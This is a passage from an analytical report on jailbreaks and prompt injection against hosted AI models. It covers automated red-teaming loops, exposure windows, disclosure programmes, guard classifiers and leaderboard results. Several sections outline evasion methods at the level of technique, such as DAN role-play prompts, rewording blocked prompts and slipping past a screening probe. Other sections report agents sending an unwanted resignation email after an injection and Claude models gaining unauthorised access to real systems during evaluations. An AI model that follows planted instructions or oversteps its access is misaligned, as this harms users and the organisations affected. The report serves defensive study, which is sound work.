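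Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them. The final attacker used only 26% as much computing as KataGo, but that comparison includes the computing KataGo used to learn Go in the first place, while the eighteenfold difference covers only the rounds of attack and repair.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that a defender might succeed by training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks, if someone could find them efficiently enough. They also suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning. In their experiment, each attacker could train against a frozen version of KataGo for as long as the researchers allowed.

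### Automated attack and repair at Google and OpenAI

Large developers now automatically search for attacks on their own models and train the models on what they find. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads.

Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attacks on Gemini 2.0 helped to train Gemini 2.5. The training made the newer model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But training alone did not make it safe, and the team considers it impossible to list every attack in advance. More capable models are also not necessarily more secure, because models that follow instructions better sometimes follow an attacker's instructions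 better too.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a browser agent. An attacking model sends a planted instruction to a simulated agent, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the instruction. The attacking model found methods that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had revealed. In one case, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks and gave the updated version to all users. The company still expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

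In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Training the attacker took about as much computing as a major round of training for OpenAI's ordinary models. In each exercise, the attacker could plant an instruction in one piece of material that a defender would read, such as a search result or a file. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting its final version. The attacker earned a reward if the planted instruction worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

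In a smaller experiment with one defender, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new method, dropped when the defender learned to resist that method, and rose again with the next one. The defender still became steadily better at resisting attacks that were not part of its training. It improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, which supports what Nasr and colleagues say about searching for new attacks during training. Liu and colleagues had already tried training an attacker and defender together, but on a much smaller scale.

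Variety among the defenders also mattered. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods when it faced only one defender, but with nine it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one often failed on others. A developer that wants its repairs to generalise therefore has reason to train its attacker against many models, including older ones.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results come from Wallace and colleagues and from a shorter account, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026).

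| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Human-written injections from a 2025 contest | 100% |
| GPT-Red's injections in the user's own messages | 99.95% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest's scenarios | More than 96% |
| Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning | More than 90% |
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | Between just over 50% and 89% |

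GPT-5.1 had failed on more than 95% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, so GPT-5.6's resistance to them is a large improvement. The last row reports the most direct test of generalisation. In one part, the team sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also excluded from training some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Training clearly carried over to these tests, but in the worst of them nearly half the attacks still worked. Some of the apparent failures may be scoring errors.

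The comparison with Go suggests some caution about the better results too. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 during a test, but it had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. The repaired KataGo also beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to attackers trained against the repaired version. OpenAI plans to train stronger successors to GPT-Red. If one of them trains against GPT-5.6 and still rarely succeeds, that will be much better evidence that the repairs generalise.

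### The cost in refused requests

A repair could also stop new variants by making a guard block more requests of every kind, so its effect on harmless requests matters as much as the drop in successful attacks. Every method that Peng and colleagues tested made the system refuse more harmless requests. Retraining the guard caused only a minimal increase, but this result may be too favourable because the team trained the guard on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals. After retraining, Anthropic's guard wrongly blocked more questions about advanced biology, where harmless and harmful requests are more alike.

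The work on prompt injection reports smaller side effects. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and general abilities, and found that the training had not reduced normal capabilities. In GPT-Red's training, a defender that declined the user's task received no reward, so refusal was a poor strategy.

Prompt injection may also be easier to defend against without hurting harmless users. An agent that finds a planted instruction in an email can ignore it and still summarise the email, so the user loses nothing. In a jailbreak, the person asking is the attacker, and the guard can resist only by withholding an answer, so harmless users with the same question are refused too. A prompt injection repair that refuses few harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that an equally effective jailbreak repair would do the same.

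### Whether cheap AI labour favours attack or repair

AI systems can now do much of the work of both attacking and defending models. Once a provider has an example of an attack, a model can write a thousand variants, and a detector can often label new examples without human help. Finding the attack takes more work, at least in Go, where it used 18 times as much computing as the repairs. Cheaper AI labour should therefore bring the largest savings in finding attacks, which helps both outside attackers and developers who test their own models.

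AI has become much better at this search. In 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while automated search broke 69%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and the ways of counting differ, so these figures don't measure a trend exactly. Even without special training, OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the human testers with a single attempt, and much better when it could practise on its target. An outsider could get similar help from a public model if its safeguards allowed it.

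Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured what happens when both sides spend more on computing. They attacked models of many sizes, mostly on tasks such as recognising spam, and then trained the models to resist the attacks. Over the range they studied, the attacker's spending A needed to keep a fixed success rate grew more slowly than the defender's spending D on training:

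A ∝ D^s, with s less than 1

If s were 1/2, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides spent four times as much, the attack success rate would rise. This was true for every model size in the study, so cheaper computing would favour the attacker if both sides increased their use of it by the same factor.

Two other findings make the long-run outcome less certain. Attacking larger trained models took more compute relative to defending them, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might eventually give the defender the advantage. Their attacks also targeted one text at a time, so the attacker had to spend compute on each new text, while the defender trained the model only once. A universal jailbreak would remove the attacker's disadvantage because it could be reused.

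Developers of hosted models also have advantages over attackers. OpenAI's attacking models have access to the private reasoning of the models they attack, which outsiders don't, and they can start before a model is released. A large developer can also afford far more computing than most attackers. Cheap AI labour therefore probably speeds repair more than attack at a large hosted service, as long as the developer keeps outspending attackers and fixes what its own tests find. This judgement applies to known kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find new kinds that GPT-Red misses, and an automated loop can't train a model against an attack that nobody has found.

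## The time between an attack and its repair

A repair protects nobody until it is deployed, even if it stops every variant of an attack. The exposure window runs from the attack's first use until the repair is deployed, and it consists of the time the defender takes to notice the attack and the time the defender takes to repair the system. Methods like Rapid Response shorten only the repair time.

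### Why noticing matters

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 200 times a day. The developer notices it after four days and takes one more day to repair the guard, so the jailbreak succeeds 200 × (4 + 1) = 1,000 times. Repairing the guard in an hour would reduce the total to about 808, while noticing the jailbreak after one day instead of four would reduce it to 400.

If an attack succeeds u times a day and takes n days to notice and r days to repair, it succeeds u(n + r) times in total. Saving a day on noticing prevents as many successful uses as saving a day on the repair, but there is often more time to save on noticing, because Anthropic can build and evaluate a new guard within hours, while an attack can go unnoticed indefinitely.

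If the jailbreak is spreading, the most harm occurs in the last days before the repair. A jailbreak that succeeds 10 times on the first day and twice as often each day after that succeeds 150 times in four days and 310 times in five. Repairing the flaw after four days instead of five would prevent more than half of those successes.

These sums measure how many times an attack is used, but harm may not grow with that number. If the first use does all the harm, noticing the attack sooner or repairing the flaw faster doesn't help.

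### How developers learn of attacks

Developers can find some attacks by monitoring their own traffic. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on misuse attempts that its threat intelligence team identified and disrupted over eight months. But rare events are hard to find in heavy traffic, especially if nobody knows what to look for. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet.

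The incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* involved the models' behaviour in tests, not jailbreaks by users, but they show that a developer may not search its records until it hears of a problem elsewhere. Anthropic already had the records it needed, but it began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026.

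Hired testers and government institutes can find an attack before the public has access to the model. If the developer also repairs it before then, there is no exposure window. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of such work with most of the leading developers. His team jailbroke every leading model it tested, although better safeguards made this much harder. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Finding attacks this quickly helps the developer, but it also suggests that a skilled attacker would not need long.

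Outsiders also report attacks to developers, some for bounties and some without pay. If these routes fail, a researcher may publish the attack, so the developer and other attackers learn of it at the same time.

Publication can also put pressure on a developer. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that a security firm found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This doesn't prove that publication sped up the fixes, because security firms often wait for a fix before they publish.

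### Attacks that stay private

An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it rarely can make the exposure window very long. If each successful use has a 1% chance of alerting the developer, the developer notices on the hundredth use on average. That takes half a day if the jailbreak succeeds 200 times a day, but nearly two years if one person uses it successfully once a week.

In both cases the attackers get about 100 uses before the developer notices. If each use does a little harm, the patient attacker does no more damage than the crowd up to that point, and less while the developer works on the repair. The patient attacker is more dangerous if a small number of uses is enough. If each use has a 1% chance of alerting the developer, someone who needs 30 answers has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of getting them all before the developer notices. With a 10% chance per use, this falls to about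 4%. The real chances may be higher, because a monitor that misses an attacker's first request will probably miss similar ones too.

Selling a jailbreak makes it harder to keep secret. Each buyer adds more uses, and any buyer may be careless or report it. Sellers can still profit if they find a few discreet buyers, and a buyer who expects the jailbreak to last will presumably pay more.

Private attacks weaken any argument based on published ones. Suppose attackers know 100 jailbreaks and publish 80, and developers block all 80. Every published attack now fails, but the other 20 still work. The record of successful repairs would look the same if attackers had kept 500 jailbreaks private.

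Repairs to published attacks may still stop some private ones if the methods are similar. Peng and colleagues think monitoring will help most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods like those of malicious users. A universal jailbreak from September 2025 gives some evidence that methods overlap. Its finder later published test results but withheld the prompt. All the jailbreak's component techniques had already appeared in published research, and someone else independently published a jailbreak based on a similar idea soon afterwards. However, the finder needed only two to three hours to make it work reliably on one model, so an attacker with the same idea could have used it before the similar one became public.

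The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports how soon after disclosure software flaws were first confirmed to have been used in attacks in the first half of 2026. In about 23% of cases, attackers had used the flaw on or before the day it was disclosed, so a defender who began work that day would have been too late to prevent the first attack. The share could be higher for jailbreaks, because they may take less skill to find than software flaws, or lower, because they leave a record on the developer's servers.

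### Jailbreaks that nobody can report

A researcher who finds a jailbreak could save the developer days or months of searching, but may have nowhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they had such programmes.

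In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address that Grok's developer gives for problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore such reports because a written record of a known danger could be used against them in court. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer ignored a report for this reason or because its safety team was overworked.

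Researchers who can report a jailbreak to a developer must often sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first apply to join their programs and agree to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's terms require secrecy even for jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others after reporting it to one.

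Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the repair would give it to everyone. They would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period, but would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement and also report it to other companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the US government intervened over the model.

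They also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A developer that advertises its models' resistance to attack has a reason to grade jailbreaks as less severe, which presumably delays the repair. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers. In its experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe the problems are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

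Both writers have a personal stake in better treatment of outside testers, but a broader survey supports part of their case. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know about the reporting channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

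Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

The two sides may have different repairs in mind. Rapid Response blocked most variants of an attack after one example, which supports the reply. But the Go program KataGo still had its underlying weakness after nine rounds of repair, which supports Google. If a lasting repair takes years, though, a developer needs temporary ones until then, and prompt reports make those possible. Google's tools are poorly suited to such reports because, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the tools let them mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that had produced it.

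A report doesn't always lead to a lasting repair. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) covers a researcher who reported two jailbreaks of Claude to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market debut in November 2026, the researcher tried one of them again and found the same prompts worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer emails about it. If this account is right, either the repair never worked or a later change undid it. A developer could catch either problem by rerunning old attacks after every update.

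The jailbreak in that account is called Inception. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) publicly warned of attacks that worked on several companies' services, including one also called Inception. If the two are the same, the method was still working about 19 months after the warning.

### One report for every developer

When one jailbreak works on several services, each developer has its own exposure window. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 200 times a day on each of four services. One developer receives a report and closes its window after five days, while the other three take 30 days to find and repair the problem themselves. The jailbreak succeeds 1,000 + 3 × 6,000 = 19,000 times in total. If all four developers had received the report at once and closed their windows after five days, the total would have been 4,000.

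Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs before the researcher could publish, and they would pay for rewards. The clearing house would also publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which would make slow repairs embarrassing.

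The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated repairs to ordinary software in a similar way since 1988. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, could extend this to more AI flaws. A researcher fills in one form of up to 30 questions, six of them required, and chooses who receives the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But when they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

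According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, experts review each FLARE-AI report that reaches the CERT Coordination Center and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. This review takes time even when a report arrives quickly, though it may save developers from spending longer on reports that turn out to be wrong.

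The wait before a jailbreak is published can also be long. In July 2026, 0din (2026), Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, published a record of a jailbreak disclosed to it nearly seven months earlier. Such a delay gives developers plenty of time to repair the weakness, but it also keeps users from learning about it. If a developer hasn't made the repair by the time of publication, the delay has protected nobody from attackers who already knew the method.

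A collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be an attractive target for theft. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks and coordinates repairs could hardly avoid storing them.

It would also need a rule for which reports should be kept secret. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluation organisation Transluce gives developers advance notice of flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and have a feasible fix. These include universal jailbreaks, but Transluce treats most problems with a model's behaviour differently. Requiring a feasible fix matters because a private warning achieves little if the developer can't act on it.

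### How much harm one success does

Peng and colleagues, who proposed Rapid Response, warn against relying on fast repair alone when a single harmful answer could directly cause substantial damage. Fast repair can limit the number of successful attacks, but a small number is reassuring only if each one does little harm. To keep the number small, a developer has to find new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, and quickly build, test and deploy repairs that work against attackers who adapt.

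Spam fits their conditions well. If someone uses a jailbreak to write 1,000 spam messages before the repair, most will probably end up in spam folders and the rest will annoy people. A repair after five days prevents almost all the harm that the jailbreak could have done in a year.

Fraud is a harder case because a criminal can keep using a good script after the jailbreak stops working. The repair prevents the criminal from using that jailbreak to get new scripts, but it does not protect the people who receive the old one. It helps more if the criminal needs the model to hold a separate conversation with each victim, since the repair then interrupts the fraud.

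People can also retain knowledge about weapons after the developer repairs the jailbreak that gave it to them. Peng and colleagues consider it important whether an attacker needs help over a long period or only a few answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models to troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. Someone troubleshooting a weapon may need to ask new questions after each failure, so a repair could stop the work halfway. But it would come too late if the group needed only one missing fact and had already obtained it. Even a small chance of this may be unacceptable because the potential harm is so severe.

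An AI agent can do harm without a person taking any further step. It may delete files, send money or break into a computer before anyone reviews its actions. During Anthropic's evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. No jailbreak was involved, and Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it later searched its records. A jailbroken agent could act just as quickly. Retraining the model afterwards would help prevent a repeat but would not undo an intrusion.

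| Misuse | What a later repair prevents | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Spam message | Nearly all the harm of a long campaign | A little annoyance |
| Fraud script | New scripts and live conversations with victims | Continued use of old scripts |
| Weapons knowledge | Further help with the project | Anything the attacker has learned |
| Agent's irreversible action | The same action next time | The action itself |

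Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that people will use a new jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting a model to repeat a swear word, before they use it on dangerous ones. A developer that investigates these minor failures might fix the vulnerability before the jailbreak does serious harm. A careful attacker could avoid giving this early warning by testing the jailbreak on a similar model that nobody monitors.

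### Measures that buy time

A developer can reduce harm during the exposure window by making an attack harder to develop or use. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make, can do both to some extent. The evidence that they work is indirect. The most thorough of Lowd and Meek's attacks on a spam filter took 68,987 test messages. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need 69 days to send them, perhaps long enough for the provider to retrain the filter several times. But an attacker with 69 accounts could send them all in one day.

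Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts or return after a ban. They can also help a developer target its response. Without reliable checks, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, though this doesn't show how many attackers such checks would stop. Criminals can use stolen identities, and some honest users have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Restricted access keeps the number of potential attackers small while testing continues. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small number of companies in late June 2026, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) reports, and opened it to the public about two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. If restricted access cuts successful misuse from 200 cases a day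 to two, even a 30-day exposure window allows only 60 cases. However, the testers who quickly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol show that a small group can be dangerous if it includes one skilled attacker.

A developer can also delay individual answers instead of the release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes classifiers that check the model's output on cyber and biological topics as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds any answer that fails the review. If such a review stopped 80% of otherwise successful attacks, successful uses in the original example would fall from 1,000 to 200, the same reduction as shortening the window from five days to one.

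Unlike a later repair, this kind of review can prevent the first harmful answer. A developer could apply the same idea to agents by holding back payments, deletions and other irreversible actions until a person or a second model approves them. Each pause slows the service for honest users, so review makes most sense for the few requests where a mistake would do serious harm. The reviewer can also make mistakes, and an attacker may find a jailbreak that works on both models.

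Delaying a model's release gives the developer time to find and fix weaknesses before outsiders can exploit them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its next leading model so that researchers could develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. At the pace Anthropic plans for most adjustments to its guards, six weeks would allow four to 42 successive adjustments, but perhaps not one repair that needs a new defence technique.

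## Jailbreak repairs in hosted models, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has been able to repair ChatGPT at any time since launching it in November 2022, and people have been looking for jailbreaks for almost as long. The best-defended models have since become much harder to jailbreak, but some other leading models still take little effort to break.

### Role-play prompts

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, users began sharing prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, gives DAN as an example of a universal jailbreak, because people could add the same text to requests about cyberattacks, weapons or sexual content.

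In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. That figure doesn't measure how long OpenAI took to block the prompt, because a prompt can stay online after it stops working, but OpenAI could have read it at any point in those months.

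Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 stopped most of the shared prompts from working reliably, but it was much less effective against the same methods in different words. When the team changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

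### Guards that developers can retrain separately

Developers at first relied mainly on refusal training. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described how to add separate guards, which they build in three steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content the guards should block and allow.
2. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each rule. It also translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
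3. They train one guard on these examples to check what users send, and another to check the answer while the model is writing it, so that the guard can stop the answer partway.

When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the guards.

An early version of the guards withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people, none of whom found a single jailbreak that got full answers to all ten test questions. But it blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing for everyday use. The team tested a more practical version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, which worked 86% of the time without the guards and 4.4% of the time with them. This version blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

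Anthropic then invited the public to attack the practical version for about a week in February 2025. Four people got answers to all eight of the challenge's questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Some customers do legitimate work that the guards would block. Anthropic lets some of them use its models without these guards, after checking that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its information secure.

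Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the next generation of guards in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output guard checked each answer without the request that prompted it, so an attacker could ask the model to disguise a harmful answer as something innocent. The new guard checks the request and the answer together. Running it on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so a probe that needs much less screens all conversations and passes on only the suspicious ones. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers the main model computes internally.

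Suppose the full guard uses 50 units of compute per exchange and the probe uses one. If the probe sends 1% of exchanges to the guard, the average is 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5 units, about a thirty-third of what running the guard every time would use. Anthropic's actual system cut compute 40-fold and refused about one request in 2,000 in real traffic. But an attacker who fools the probe never faces the full guard.

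CNAS reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for this system in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they found narrower ones. So Anthropic had reduced refusals and computing costs without an obvious loss of protection.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the effort an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two models released six months apart. The expert took ten minutes on the first model, using a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

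AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The seven hours needed to find a jailbreak is less than one working day, although AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

AISI doesn't name the two models, so they may come from different developers. The 40-fold difference therefore doesn't show how much repairs improved any one developer's model. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas, and jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse often took much less time to find, even on the same model.

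AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, guards that monitor conversations as they happen, and more effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. It found little sign that models become safer simply by becoming more capable. Among models in a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The developer's effort and spending on safeguards seemed to matter most.

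In 2026 AISI continued to break new models, often within hours, and introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) lets readers compare developers directly. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

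The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tried on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it was tried on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tried on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of that set, or 54 requests.

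| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, although the expert had not designed them for any particular model.

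The average cost is low partly because it spreads the cost of the search over every jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, correcting for near-duplicates. Excluding biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result by describing a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain.

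The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do, because if 0.3% worked, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. At that rate, an attacker would expect to try about 333 combinations before finding one that works. The bound is the cost of such a random search, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches differently.

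Timm and colleagues' leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they are expensive to run, though the team notes that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) covers both fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed attacks almost never worked, but adaptive ones still sometimes did.

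The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbreak could count as a success even if its instructions would fail in practice. But its automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so there may be more jailbreaks than the table shows.

### Did the weaker defenders move?

FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend against each class. The developers of Grok and Gemini could therefore have defended against these attacks, but apparently did not do so adequately. If so, the results for these models show little about whether attackers can outpace a defender who uses the last move.

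Grok's developer seems to have strengthened its defenses in one domain, biology, between versions 4.3 and 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it fits AISI's finding that robustness depends on where developers put their effort.

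Developers seem to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts because they expected the originals to be less effective after such repairs. The adapted versions still worked on two of the four models. Shen and colleagues saw the same weakness in GPT-3.5 in 2023, when small changes made prompts work again after an update had mostly stopped them.

A developer might also accept more jailbreaks in return for fewer refusals. The leaderboard measures only how models respond to harmful requests, so a model could do well by blocking most of a subject. This was partly true of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed that safeguard in August, so the biology result doesn't show how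 well the model resists jailbreaks when it also answers biology students' questions.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is unusually well documented, though mostly by Anthropic itself. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When Anthropic launched them on 9 June, it gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows why. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a fully working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8.

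The guards had to keep Fable 5's users from reaching that ability. As in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe screened all traffic and a larger classifier checked what the probe flagged. Anthropic had trained the guards on harmful exchanges and repeatedly added attacks from its own automated testers. When the guards blocked a request, Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead. In one hacking test that did not try to evade them, the guards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model may have done some of the work before then.

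Anthropic also set the guards to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. A minor jailbreak might then get answers to some of these requests but not to dangerous ones. The company also began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the company, two governments' testers and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agent tasks within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker publicly claimed another jailbreak after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real one.

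The government acted on a different report, from researchers at Amazon. Its export control order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone that day.

Accounts of why the government issued the order differ. According to CNAS, it did so after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and officials called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said the order gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company argued that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

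The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its post on the model's return, Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. It described the work as routine cyber defence. Willison (2026) points to similar criticism from the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who argued that the export controls harmed US cyber defence. CNAS still considered the severity unresolved on 26 June.

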